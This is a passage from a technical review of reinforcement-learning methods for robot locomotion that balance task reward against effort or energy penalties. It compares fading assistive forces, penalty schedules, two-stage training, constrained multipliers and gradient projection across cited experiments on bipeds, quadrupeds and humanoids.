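This kind of schedule can correct a penalty weight that is too high, because the weight falls again when the model stops walking well. The designer chooses the minimum task performance and the schedule sets the weight during training, an approach similar to the constrained methods in the next section. Two runs can therefore end with different weights, so their total rewards are not comparable.

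### Help that fades while the penalty stays high

Another approach keeps the effort penalty high from the start and makes the task easier instead. Yu, Turk and Liu (2018), in *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, did this with simulated bipeds, a quadruped and a six-legged creature. Two artificial forces act on the character's pelvis. In simplified form, they are

F_side = −k_p·y − 0.1·k_p·(sideways speed)

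F_forward = k_d·(v_target − v)

where y is the distance from the centre line. The sideways force acts like a spring with a damper and prevents the character from toppling left or right. The forward force pushes it towards the target speed.

Both k_p and k_d start at 2,000. If the units are standard metric ones, a character that stands still when it should be moving at 1 m/s receives a forward push of 2,000 N, about four times the weight of the 50 kg biped. It therefore moves at nearly the right speed whatever its legs do. The character can first learn to balance with low effort, and has to propel itself only as the push weakens.

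#### How the help fades

Within each episode, the help weakens by 25% every three seconds. After each policy update, the program checks whether the character stays up for at least six seconds and whether its average return is at least 70% of what it achieved with full help. If it passes both tests, the next episodes start with help one level lower. Yu and colleagues added the return test because a character could pass the balance test by standing still.

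The cycle continues until the combined strength, √(k_p² + k_d²), is below 5. A final round of training then removes the help. At a 25% drop per level, this takes 23 reductions. The printed algorithm instead multiplies the strength by 25%, which would take only five reductions, but the description in the text supports the slower version.

They also tried a rule that adapts more closely to the character. Once the policy reaches 80% of its original return, the program tests five combinations of reductions in the two forces. It chooses the largest reduction at which the current policy still gets 60% of the original return. This version also produced walking and running but needed about twice as much data.

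#### Results for the walking biped

Yu and colleagues measured effort as the average size of the vector of joint torques. Some runs also used a mirror loss to encourage symmetry.

| Training method | Penalty weight | Average effort |
|---|---|---|
| Fading help and mirror loss | 0.4 | 2.01 |
| Fading help only | 0.4 | 2.98 |
| Plain training | 0.4 | No successful walk |
| Plain training | 0.1 | 5.96 |

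Without help, the characters usually learned to stand still or fall slowly. When the weight was lowered from 0.4 to 0.1, the biped learned to walk with plain training, but its gait was jerky and took three times as much effort as the best gait.

In the failures at a weight of 0.4, plain training missed walking policies that scored well above standing still under the same reward. At a target speed of 1 m/s, each step earns a survival bonus of 4 points and loses 3 points per m/s of speed error, so a standing biped earns at most 1 point. The best walking policy loses about 0.8 points to effort and keeps about 3.2, before small deductions for tilting and drifting. The jerky gait would lose 2.4 points to effort at a weight of 0.4 and keep about 1.6.

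Three changes together reduced effort from 5.96 to 2.01: the higher weight, the fading help and the mirror loss. With the higher weight and the help but no mirror loss, effort was 2.98, so the mirror loss accounts for about a quarter of the total reduction. No experiment started with a weight of 0.1 and raised it to 0.4, which would have shown whether the artificial forces add anything to a simple penalty schedule.

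#### Help that the robot learns to depend on

Yu and colleagues first tried to keep the character balanced with a wall on each side. The gap between the walls started out too narrow for the character to fall, then gradually widened. The character learned to lean on a wall, which reduced the penalty for falling. As the gap widened, it leaned further, until the walls were too far apart and it fell.

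A wall can hold up a leaning body without any motor effort, so a high effort penalty probably made leaning more attractive. The springs can also support a body that drifts to one side, but their force weakens gradually, and the reward subtracts 3 points for each metre the character strays from the centre line. These differences may explain why only the springs worked.

A virtual treadmill failed even at the first level. Yu and colleagues suspect that it helped too little, because the character still had to work to match the speed of the moving ground.

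#### Loosening the rules for a jump

*ASAP* (2025) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to copy recorded human movements, including long jumps. Early in training, the robot often failed and learned to stay on the ground to avoid landing penalties. To prevent this, the researchers at first ended an episode only if the robot strayed 1.5 m from the recorded motion, then gradually tightened the limit to 0.3 m.

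The loose limit lets a robot that cannot yet jump continue the episode and practise balancing. Once the limit is tight, a robot that stays on the ground during a large jump soon exceeds it, loses the rest of the episode and receives a termination penalty with a weight of 200. Staying on the ground is therefore a poor choice by the end of training, even though the penalty for a bad landing remains.

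Gao and colleagues also started episodes at random points in the movement, including in mid-air, so the robot could learn to land before it had learned to take off. This directly helps the search because the robot no longer has to make many penalized attempts before it reaches the later part of the task.

The training command released with their code also gradually increases the penalties, with a step of 0.00001, and sets a step of 0.000025 for the distance limit. If each update changes the penalties and the limit by their respective steps as a fraction of their current values, the penalties take about 69,000 updates to double, and the limit takes about 64,000 to fall from 1.5 m to 0.3 m.

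### Training in two stages

Freitag and colleagues tested penalty schedules on a wider range of tasks than the other researchers here. Their reward, (1 − w)·r_base + w·r_aux, combines task terms with terms for effort and smoothness. Training begins with w = 0. When the robot stops improving at the task, w rises to its target value and stays there.

#### When to switch

The program detects a plateau in five steps:

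1. It averages the base reward over the last 1,000 training steps.
2. It smooths the result with a 20-point moving average.
3. It fits a straight line to the most recent 75 values, using a method that gives outliers less influence than ordinary least squares.
4. It checks whether the slope has stayed below 0.001 for ten checks in a row.
5. It checks whether the base reward is more than 1.5 times the average that a random policy earned in the first 10,000 steps.

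The last condition is needed because the reward is also flat before learning begins. This condition works only if the random policy's average reward is positive. If a random policy averages −10, the condition requires a reward above −15, which the robot satisfies without learning anything. If task rewards are negative, the designer would have to require a fixed improvement over the random policy's average instead.

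#### Raising the weight

In the main experiments, w increases linearly over 200,000 steps. Training lasts 2 million steps for the simulated bodies and robot arms and 1 million for a mobile robot.

When w rises linearly, the usual penalty weight, λ = w/(1 − w), rises slowly at first and then faster. With a target of w = 0.75, the final λ is 3. Halfway through the rise, w is 0.375 and λ is 0.6. Three quarters of the way through, λ is about 1.3, so more than half of the increase comes in the last 50,000 steps. A robot that copes well for most of the rise may therefore still freeze near the end.

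#### Reusing stored experience

Both training algorithms in these experiments, SAC and TD3, learn partly from a replay buffer, which stores up to a million past steps. If each step were stored with a single total reward, steps from the first stage would still include no effort penalty long after the penalty had risen. Freitag and colleagues instead store r_base and r_aux separately and compute the total each time the algorithm uses a step.

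Suppose a step earned a base reward of 0.8 and an auxiliary reward of −0.6. The step counts as 0.8 in the first stage, 0.45 once w reaches 0.25, and 0.1 at w = 0.5. The robot can learn from its earlier successes under the current penalty without repeating them. Schumacher and colleagues also relabel stored rewards as their effort weight changes. Algorithms that discard old experience after each update have nothing to relabel, so they apply the new weight to the next batch.

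#### Results

Freitag and colleagues compared the two-stage method with training on the full reward from the start. They ran each configuration three times and used the same schedule settings for every task.

| Tasks | Target w | Measure | Full reward from the start | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four robot-arm tasks | 0.25 | Success | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| Mobile robot | 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | Success | 52.4% | 65.8% |
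| Twelve control-suite tasks | 0.5 | Base reward | 0.419 | 0.594 |

The two-stage method also raised the full reward, from 0.282 to 0.349 on the robot-arm tasks and from 0.637 to 0.690 on the control suite. On average, its policies scored better on the same reward that ordinary training had used, which is evidence that ordinary training had failed. A higher base reward alone would not have shown this, since the new policies might have used too much effort.

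The largest improvement came on a task in which a finger has to keep an object spinning. Two-stage training raised the full reward from 0.44 to 0.83 with SAC and from 0.46 to 0.77 with TD3. Agents trained in two stages performed the task almost perfectly, while agents trained the ordinary way did not learn it at all.

The control-suite rewards are higher than the printed formula allows. With w = 0.5, a base reward of at most 1 and a penalty term that is never positive, the total cannot exceed 0.5. The evaluation probably adds a constant to the penalty term. If the term is 1 instead of 0 at zero effort, an agent that does nothing scores 0.5, close to what ordinary training achieved on the spinning task. The constant does not change which policy is better when all episodes have the same length.

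#### Which parts matter

Exactly when the switch happened made little difference, provided the first stage was long enough. On five tasks, switching after 500,000 or 1 million steps worked about as well as the plateau test. Switching after 250,000 steps did worse but still clearly beat training on the full reward from the start.

Two other triggers used fixed thresholds, one for the base reward and one for the actor's training loss. On a task with a swimming fish, the agent never reached either threshold, so the penalty never took effect. These triggers produced the highest base rewards in the comparison, but only because the agent trained on the fish task without any penalty. A designer who uses a threshold should check that the penalty took effect.

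Raising w at once or over 50,000, 100,000 or 200,000 steps also gave similar results, though slower changes did slightly better. Freitag and colleagues suggest that a sudden change does limited harm because the task reward is still part of the full reward. By contrast, Cheng and Huan's sensor policy became unstable or ended up worse when their curriculum moved too fast. Their policy had to learn new decisions as the curriculum advanced, whereas a robot that has finished the first stage already knows the task.

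Freitag and colleagues tested what the second stage needs from the first by erasing either the trained networks or the stored experience at the switch. Erasing the networks made training temporarily unstable, and erasing the experience made results more variable, but final performance was similar in both cases. Although they conclude that both are vital, their results, from two tasks with two runs each, support the weaker claim that either one is usually enough. A new network can learn from stored successes, and a trained network can quickly produce new successes while w is still small.

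Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, reached a different conclusion with an earlier version of the method. They found that it succeeded mainly because of the trained networks, and that erasing the stored experience changed little. That version switched to the full reward at once, so a new network would have had to learn the task with the whole penalty in place. This may be why the trained networks mattered more.

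The earlier experiments also showed that a schedule helped more when the penalty weight was larger, and most on tasks where the penalty interfered with learning. It made little difference on tasks that were easy even with the penalty, or on tasks that the agent could not learn even without it.

### When the robot stops moving again

A robot that learns the task first may still stop doing it. On the robot-arm tasks, the two-stage method kept success near 100% at w = 0.25. At 0.5, success was lower, though still higher than with ordinary training, and at 0.75 it was close to zero for both methods.

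The collapse at 0.75 probably reflects a fault in the reward. The arms could learn these tasks without the penalty, so the policies seem to have lost the ability to do them. If the task reward is at most 1 per step, then at w = 0.75 moving can increase the total reward only if it adds less than a third of a point per step to the combined penalties on effort, jerk and abrupt action. At w = 0.25, the limit is 3 points. Raising w more slowly would not change these limits.

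The mobile robot task shows more clearly how a reward can go wrong after the switch. The robot receives 10 points for reaching its goal, which ends the episode. In one version, Freitag and colleagues included this reward in r_base, so it was worth only 5 points at w = 0.5. The SAC policy then did worse at the task in the second stage, and they found that pursuing only the auxiliary terms had become the better policy.

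These auxiliary terms can be positive because the researchers did not want to give the robot an incentive to crash early. At w = 0.5, driving smoothly, at the right speed and near the planned path earns up to 0.75 points per step, so seven more steps of good driving can earn more than reaching the goal. Leaving the goal reward at its full 10 points improved the results, but fourteen extra steps can still earn more than that. A schedule only postpones this conflict between driving well and finishing. A designer could remove it by making the auxiliary terms zero or negative and adding a large enough penalty for crashing.

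The two-stage method also lowered the full reward on some tasks. With TD3, the reward for the swimming fish fell from 0.51 to 0.38, although the three runs varied widely. On a task of turning an object with a finger, the reward fell from 0.71 to 0.65 with SAC and from 0.56 to 0.49 with TD3. Freitag and colleagues say this happens mostly where the agent earns little task reward and, under ordinary training, exploits the auxiliary terms. On such tasks, an agent that tries and fails scores less than one that barely moves.

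If a robot freezes after the switch, policies saved while the penalty was rising are good candidates for the scoring test described earlier, because each is a working gait adapted to a different weight. If any beats the frozen policy under the final reward, a slower rise or smaller updates may help. If none does, a smaller final weight is more promising. The last policy that still moves well may also be good enough to use.

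Schedules add more settings to choose. Hwangbo and colleagues' rule has two, while Schumacher and colleagues' has a threshold, a step size and two rates. Freitag and colleagues' plateau test has even more, though the same values worked across 17 tasks. Freitag and colleagues also mention a three-stage schedule for autonomous trucks that its developers found largely ineffective. Before tuning a schedule, a designer can train once with no penalty. If the robot still fails to learn the task, postponing the penalty will not help.

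## Putting the task first and saving effort second

Even with a penalty schedule, somebody has to choose the final weight. The alternative is to rank the task above saving effort, so that training reduces effort only among policies that already do the task. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes the strict version, in which even a tiny gain in the first aim outweighs a large gain in the second. No saving in effort can then make up for a loss of task reward, so there is no λ to set. Practical methods only approximate this ranking, and they use different criteria for good enough task performance.

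### The cost of a weight sweep

Designers usually find λ by training at least one policy with each of several candidate weights and keeping the policy they like best. Mahankali and colleagues trained three policies at each of nine weights, or 27 training runs per task. Huang and colleagues also tried nine energy weights, between 0.001 and 0.1, for the humanoid robot BRUCE, which takes about four hours per run to converge. None of the weights gave a satisfactory balance, because the lower ones saved too little energy and the higher ones made the robot unstable and prone to falls.

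Sometimes one effort weight produces too little movement and the next one tried produces too much. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, simulated the Minitaur, a small quadruped, and rewarded it in proportion to its speed. With a penalty weight of 0.003 on motor power, it stood still. At 0.001 and below, it ran to the end of the course at an average of about 1.25 m/s. When reward and effort both grow roughly in proportion to speed, the best speed is either zero or the maximum, so a finer sweep of weights might not have produced a moderate walk.

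The designer may also have to repeat the sweep for each new task. Peri and colleagues' simulated dog walked well at one penalty weight, but the same weight made it crawl when it should have run.

### Minimising energy at the best task return

Mahankali and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a constrained problem:

minimise F(π) subject to J(π) = J*

Here F is the policy's discounted energy use, J is its discounted task reward, and J* is the highest J that any policy can reach. The usual way to handle such a condition is to charge for the shortfall at an adjustable rate α, called a Lagrange multiplier:

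L(π, α) = F(π) + α·(J* − J(π))

Training minimizes L over policies while maximizing it over α ≥ 0. If a policy falls short of J*, raising α increases L without limit, so that policy cannot be the solution. If a policy reaches J*, the second term is zero and only the energy remains to be minimized.

For a fixed α, minimising L is the same as maximising αJ − F, or equivalently J − F/α. This is the weighted sum with λ = 1/α, except that training now adjusts the weight. Suppose walking earns a task return of 100 and uses 50 units of energy, while a frozen robot earns 40 and uses none. At α = 0.5, freezing scores 20 and walking scores 0. But the frozen robot is 60 points short of the best return, so α keeps rising, and once it passes 0.83, walking scores higher.

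Nobody knows J* in advance, so Mahankali and colleagues train a second policy, π′, on the task reward alone and use its return instead. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Run both policies in the simulator.
2. Update π to increase αJ − F.
3. Update π′ to increase J.
4. Raise α if π earns less task reward than π′, and lower it if π earns more.

(The printed gradient for α has the opposite sign, which would make effort count for more whenever π fell behind. The multiplier update that Huang and colleagues print has the same slip.)

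The second policy, π′, does during training what the scoring test for frozen robots described earlier does. If π freezes while π′ walks, the gap in task return shows that a better policy exists, and training reduces the weight on the effort penalty. But π′ is also learning, so π only has to match what task-only training has achieved so far. If task-only training does badly, π can meet the condition with a low task return.

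#### Flat ground, rough ground and top speed

The first comparison used a simulated Go1 on flat ground. The robot had to move at least as fast as a commanded speed between 0 and 1 m/s, and it lost no reward for going faster. The two-policy method earned more task reward than any of the nine fixed weights at every commanded speed.

The ranked method also used slightly more energy per metre than the best fixed weight, 0.005, at low commands, and about the same at higher ones. This is because a policy trained with a fixed weight gives up a little task reward whenever the weighted energy saving is larger, whereas one trained with the ranked method uses the energy to keep the reward. The ranked method still used less energy than training with no penalty.

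On ground with bumps of up to 15 cm, the method earned as much task reward as the fixed weights at low commanded speeds and more from 0.4 m/s upward. It also used less energy per metre than the best fixed weight. The same method reached 2.86 m/s in the top-speed test described earlier, where the best fixed weight was zero.

The ranking alone does not explain these two results. On rough ground, task-only training did not perform well, and π′ is trained that way, so it should have been easy to match. In the speed test, π was 35% faster than a policy from ordinary task-only training. Mahankali and colleagues suggest that an energy penalty can improve exploration or make it easier to work out which actions earned the reward, and that changing its weight during training may also help. They did not test these explanations separately.

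The method also took less computing time. It needed three runs per task instead of 27, although each run trains two policies and so takes roughly twice as much computation.

#### Trials on the robot

On a real Go1, the policy trained for top speed reached about 2.5 m/s and was still accelerating when the test ended. A policy trained with a fixed weight of 0.01 reached about 1.5 m/s. That weight produced one of the slowest policies in the sweep, so the trial is better evidence that the fast gait works on hardware than of how large its advantage is. The policies trained without an energy penalty were faster in simulation, but they looked unsafe to run.

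Mahankali and colleagues also trained a policy to follow commands in all directions, using only a tracking reward and the energy term. It did about as well as a policy trained with a conventional many-term reward, though it was better at fast running and worse at fast turning. It used similar or less energy at every command. The real robot kept its feet on the ground longer at low speeds and galloped at its top speed.

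This training also ended an episode whenever power exceeded 800 W in a single step, because high commands had triggered the robot's emergency stop. Making energy the second priority had not been enough to keep power within the hardware's limits.

### A required level of return

The earlier form of this idea sets a fixed level of task return instead of training a second policy to find one. Bohez and colleagues minimise the cost subject to

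J(π) ≥ R

where the designer chooses R. The multiplier sets the task's share w of the total weight, between 0 and 1, and the policy maximises

w·(J − R) − (1 − w)·F

Training begins with w close to 1, because the robot cannot yet meet the requirement. As the return passes R, w falls and effort begins to matter. This resembles two-stage training, but w can rise again if the robot gets worse at the task.

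With a single multiplier, the Minitaur alternated between moving too fast with high effort and too slowly with low effort. Bohez and colleagues therefore trained a network to output a separate multiplier for each state, which kept the speed closer to the target.

The table gives the robot's average effort penalty, mainly motor power, and the error in its average speed for policies trained at three target speeds. The fixed-weight policies received no extra reward for exceeding the target.

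| Target (m/s) | Fixed weight 0.003 | Fixed weight 0.001 | Fixed weight 0.0003 | Required return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.10 m/s, 36 W | −0.01 m/s, 104 W | +0.07 m/s, 112 W | +0.01 m/s, 127 W |
| 0.3 | −0.30 m/s, 50 W | +0.06 m/s, 155 W | +0.16 m/s, 213 W | +0.04 m/s, 90 W |
| 0.5 | −0.50 m/s, 61 W | +0.13 m/s, 251 W | +0.13 m/s, 333 W | +0.05 m/s, 143 W |

At the largest weight, the robot stood still whatever the target speed. At 0.3 and 0.5 m/s, the required return gave a smaller error than any fixed weight and used over 40% less power than the fixed weight of 0.001. At 0.1 m/s, that weight was just as accurate as the required return and used 18% less power.

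A required return preserves task performance only up to the level the designer sets. In another test, a simulated humanoid had to earn a reward of at least 0.9 out of 1 per step. When it only had to stand, it kept a reward of 0.998 and used 83% less control effort than under the benchmark's standard reward, which includes a bonus for low effort. When it had to walk, it slowed down until its reward was 0.903, compared with 0.984 without any effort term, and its effort fell by only about 20%.

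If the required task reward is too low, the robot may freeze again. Under the exponential tracking reward, a robot that stands still when commanded to move at 0.1 m/s earns 0.961 per step. A requirement of 0.9 would allow it to stand still for every command below about 0.16 m/s. If the requirement applied only to the average over all commands, the robot could perform poorly on the commands that take the most effort. Requiring the maximum return avoids both problems, but leaves little room to save energy when any increase in speed raises the reward.

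### Limits on energy and on the motors

The constraint can also apply to energy use, as when Huang and colleagues capped it for the robot BRUCE. Staying under the cap then takes priority over the task, so a cap that is too low can prevent the robot from walking.

They chose the cap with another sweep. A conventionally trained policy used about 100 joules in a 24-second episode at 0.1 m/s, so they tried caps of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules. They looked for the lowest cap at which the robot still learned to stay up as quickly as the conventional policy, and settled on 60 joules. A finer search could have lowered it to about 50. Trying five caps is not much less work than trying nine weights, but joules are easier to reason about because the designer can start from the measured energy use of a working policy. They raised the cap to 70 joules at 0.15 m/s and 80 at 0.2 m/s.

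On the real robot, the capped policy used 1.75 W, less than a fifth of the 9.12 W that a model-based controller used. The multiplier was not hard to tune. Step sizes of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 all brought the energy to about 60 joules, though the energy overshot for longer with the smallest step. But the approach did not extend well to more constraints. When Huang and colleagues added limits on self-collision, foot clearance and foot speed at contact, the robot's episodes became much shorter.

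#### Motor limits as constraints, energy as a penalty

The best recent results for a quadruped come from combining constraints with an effort penalty. *LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) trained a Go2 to cross rough ground this way. The constraints keep joint torque, speed and acceleration, changes in action, and body tilt within what the hardware can bear, and an ordinary penalty applies to absolute mechanical power.

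When the robot exceeds a limit, the training program treats the episode as if it might have ended there. The probability of that ending grows with the size of the violation, up to 25%, and the program reduces the reward for that step and all later steps in proportion.

The table compares versions of the design in simulation. The last column gives the share of time that the worst joint spent beyond the limit it broke most often.

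| Training | Cost of transport | Terrain level reached | Time beyond limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits and energy penalty | 0.28 | 3.11 | 0.5% |
| Limits only | 1.18 | 3.72 | 0.9% |
| Energy penalty only | 1.53 | 2.5 | 53.4% |
| Energy penalty, with limits as ordinary penalties | 0.34 | 3.01 | 1.9% |
| Conventional reward with many terms | 0.64 | 3.0 | 13.3% |

Compared with the conventional reward, the mixed design cut the cost of transport by 56% and the time spent beyond the limits by 96%, and it handled similar terrain. With the energy penalty but no limits, the robot exploited errors in the simulator and used more energy per metre than it did with no penalty at all. Turning the limits into ordinary penalties was less reliable, and only one of the three penalty weights that Kordos and colleagues tried led to a stable trot.

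Kordos and colleagues tested a range of weights for the energy penalty and found that each increase saved energy but reduced the difficulty of the terrain the robot could cross. They chose 0.008, the largest value that preserved most of the robot's climbing ability, and raised the weight from zero to that value over the first 12,000 iterations.

An untrained robot facing the full energy penalty might have settled on standing still before it found an efficient gait, which would explain why the penalty had to be raised gradually. With limits but no energy penalty, a 15 kg robot with a cost of transport of 1.18 would use about 174 W at 1 m/s. At full weight, the penalty would subtract 1.39 points per step for that gait, while walking at 1 m/s adds only 0.98 points over standing still. The final gait uses about 41 W and loses 0.33 points per step.

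A strict ranking would have rejected this policy in favour of the one trained with limits only, which crossed harder terrain in simulation. But on a real course with 10 cm and 20 cm platforms and a ramp down, the robot succeeded in four of five attempts with the energy-penalty policy and in none with the limits-only policy. The limits-only policy bounded, with all four feet off the ground about a quarter of the time, which left little margin for timing errors. When Kordos and colleagues added a 20-millisecond delay in simulation, its speed error rose from 0.17 to 0.47 m/s, while the energy-penalty policy's rose from 0.19 to 0.26 m/s. Putting the task first helps only to the extent that the simulated return predicts how well the robot does the real task.

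### Removing the part of the update that hurts the task

Peri and colleagues train a single policy and put the ranking into each update. Two critics predict task reward and effort separately, and each gives a gradient, a direction in the space of the network's parameters. Let g_R be the gradient of the task loss and g_E the gradient of the effort loss. Training reduces both losses by moving against their gradients. Before adding the two, the method, which Peri and colleagues call PEGrad, removes the part of g_E that lies along g_R:

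g_E⊥ = g_E − (g_R·g_E / g_R·g_R)·g_R

If the task gradient is g_R = (1, 0) and the effort gradient is g_E = (−0.6, 0.8), their dot product is −0.6, so the rule subtracts −0.6·(1, 0) from g_E and leaves (0, 0.8). Adding the original gradients would give (0.4, 0.8), which keeps only 40% of the progress on the task. Adding the projected effort gradient to g_R instead gives (1, 0.8), which keeps all of it.

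That progress comes with a smaller reduction in effort. For a small step, the predicted reduction is the dot product of g_E with the update, which is 0.40 for the original sum and only 0.04 for the projected one. Improving at the task raises effort here, and the projected part only slightly more than offsets that increase. Most of the energy saving therefore has to come later, when the task gradient opposes g_E less strongly.

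The method also shortens g_E⊥ if it is longer than g_R. With an effort gradient ten times as large, (−6, 8), the projection leaves (0, 8), which the method shortens to (0, 1).

This rescaling matters because, even after projection, the effort part can raise the task loss if the step is too large. Suppose the task loss is x + y²/2 and training starts at (0, 0), where the loss is 0 and its gradient is (1, 0). The effort part, (0, 8), is at right angles to that gradient, but a step of 0.1 against their sum, (1, 8), leads to (−0.1, −0.8) and raises the task loss to 0.22. If the effort part is shortened to (0, 1), the step leads to (−0.1, −0.1) and the loss falls to −0.095.

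#### Results in simulation and on a Go2

Peri and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated tasks with a quadruped, a dog and a humanoid. Compared with standard training, it reduced effort, measured as torque rather than energy use, by 64% on average with similar task performance. On four of the six quadruped and dog tasks, it found a better combination of return and effort than any of the fixed weights did. The humanoid also learned to walk and run in fewer steps.

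In the walking test on the real Go2 described earlier, the projected policy drew 19.7% less battery current and applied 15.8% less torque than the policy with a hand-tuned torque penalty. When the robot stood still, the hand-tuned policy drew about 6% less current. Outdoors, the projected policy drew about 25% less current on concrete and 8% less on grass, but these results come from only two trials each, and the robot sometimes walked more slowly than commanded.

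Some of the difference may come from how each method measured effort rather than from the projection. According to the published list of rewards, the tuned policy was penalised for squared torque, while the projection method minimised absolute torque. A fairer test would use the same measure for both.

#### The variant that saved too much

Peri and colleagues also adapted an older projection method that changes the effort gradient only when it conflicts with the task gradient, meaning their dot product is negative. Otherwise it adds the two gradients unchanged. The variant had no rescaling. On all four humanoid tasks, it ended with almost no task reward, and the humanoid fell over with hardly any actuation. It also lost considerable return on the quadruped tasks and on the dog's run and trot tasks.

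They suspect that the missing rescaling is the cause. In the example with (−6, 8), this variant would update along (1, 8), so effort would dominate the update even though the projection had removed the conflict.

Projecting gradients only when they conflict can work in other settings. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to put task rewards ahead of terms such as torque penalties. Over 13 simulated robot tasks, the method beat ordinary training by 4.6% on average, with larger gains where the gradients conflicted more. It kept designers' existing weights for each reward term, and its training algorithm limits how far one update can change the policy. Either feature could have prevented the collapse that Peri and colleagues saw.

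### Keeping the scores apart

Some methods keep a separate score for each aim during training instead of ranking or combining the aims. They return a set of policies with different trade-offs. In the Farama Foundation's *MO-Mountaincarcontinuous*, a version of the mountain car task, each step gives a score of −1 for time and a separate score for fuel, equal to minus the size of the action.

The usual rule is to discard a policy only if another is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The policies that remain are called non-dominated. This rule cannot discard the policy of leaving a car parked, because any policy that moves the car uses more fuel. The degenerate policy therefore remains among the non-dominated ones, and somebody has to decide not to use it.

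In *PROMO*, Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026) trained one policy for a Go2 robot that takes as input the relative importance of following commands, staying stable and saving energy. An operator can change these priorities while the robot is running. Of 100 settings tried in simulation, 67 gave non-dominated behaviour. On the real robot, changing the setting lowered energy use per unit of distance by up to 30.4% compared with equal priorities.

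In effect, this moves the sweep from training to operation. A designer can try 100 trade-offs with one trained policy, and switch to another when the battery runs low. The operator still sets weights, and the policy maximises a weighted sum for each setting. Mousa and colleagues also gave contact timing, posture and similar requirements fixed weights that the operator can't change. With this separation, the robot fell in 6% of difficult tests, compared with up to 21.8% under other arrangements of the reward.

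### How much tuning is left

Peri and colleagues call their method hyperparameter-free, and Mahankali and colleagues say theirs removes the need to tune λ. Both methods reduce the search for a single effort weight, but both still require some choices.

Mahankali and colleagues started the effort weight at 0.005 on flat ground, 25 times the 0.0002 they used on rough ground and for top speed. In their sweep of fixed weights on flat ground, 0.005 was also the best. They do not report how well the method works from other starting values, so a designer with a new robot might have to try several.

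The multiplier also needs a step size. They used 0.01 with a momentum of 0.99, which carries most of each change over into the next. With the usual form of momentum, the multiplier keeps changing for roughly a hundred iterations after the two policies perform equally well. Huang and colleagues' test suggests that a wide range of step sizes can work, but they tested only one robot at one speed. The swings that Bohez and colleagues saw show that a single multiplier can be hard to stabilize.

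In the projection method, the units of effort can still act as a weight. The rescaling cancels a change of units only when the effort gradient is longer than the task gradient. If the effort gradient is shorter, measuring effort in units ten times larger makes its part of the update ten times smaller.

#### A guarantee for a small step

The guarantee that projection does not harm the task also relies on assumptions that do not hold during training. *DAMPER* (Ko, Goo and Hong, 2026) uses projection to make actions smoother and proves that every sufficiently small step reduces the task loss, provided the critic and the sampled experience stay fixed. In training, the critic changes and can be wrong about which actions earn the most reward.

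In the experiments, the method reduced jitter in all 12 combinations of task and training algorithm. With the TD3 algorithm, however, the measured return also fell on two walking tasks, Hopper and Walker, although no single small step should have lowered the predicted return.

The proof covers plain gradient steps, but Peri and colleagues pass the combined gradient to Adam, an optimizer that scales each parameter's change separately. This scaling can change the angle between two perpendicular gradients, so an update meant to save effort can again work against the task.

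Ko and colleagues also keep a parameter, η, that sets how strongly to amplify a weak smoothness gradient. At η = 0 they only cap the gradient's length, as Peri and colleagues do, and at η = 1 they stretch it to match the task gradient's length. The designer has to set η as well, but it lies between 0 and 1 whatever the units of the cost.

#### What the task reward leaves out

Ranking the task above effort protects only what the task reward measures. Judged by that reward alone, the leg-dragging gait described earlier was a correct way to save effort. A fixed weight on effort could have produced the same gait, but a ranking makes gaps in the task reward easier to exploit, because training keeps reducing effort as long as the task return does not fall.

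For the real Go2, Peri and colleagues added more reward terms. Besides rewarding the policy for tracking speed and turning, they rewarded it for moving like the recorded robot and for keeping its feet in the air, and penalized it for bouncing, rocking and tilting. Each term had its own weight, from 0.05 for rocking to 2.5 for tilting. The projection removed one weight, but these seven remained.

One proposal is to rank the other reward terms as well, with a separate critic for each. *LPPG-RL* (2025) tests a ranking of several aims in a simple two-dimensional navigation task. Swapping the priority of two goals changed which one the agent favoured. To rank the terms for a walking robot, the designer would have to decide whether an upright body matters more than foot clearance in every situation. Weighting the terms would at least let a large gain in one make up for a small loss in the other.

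The measure of effort matters under any ranking. On two humanoid tasks, Peri and colleagues replaced absolute torque with mechanical power, and the method again saved effort without losing task reward. The method reduces whatever the formula includes, so ranking does nothing to reduce what the formula leaves out, such as the heat from holding a joint still.
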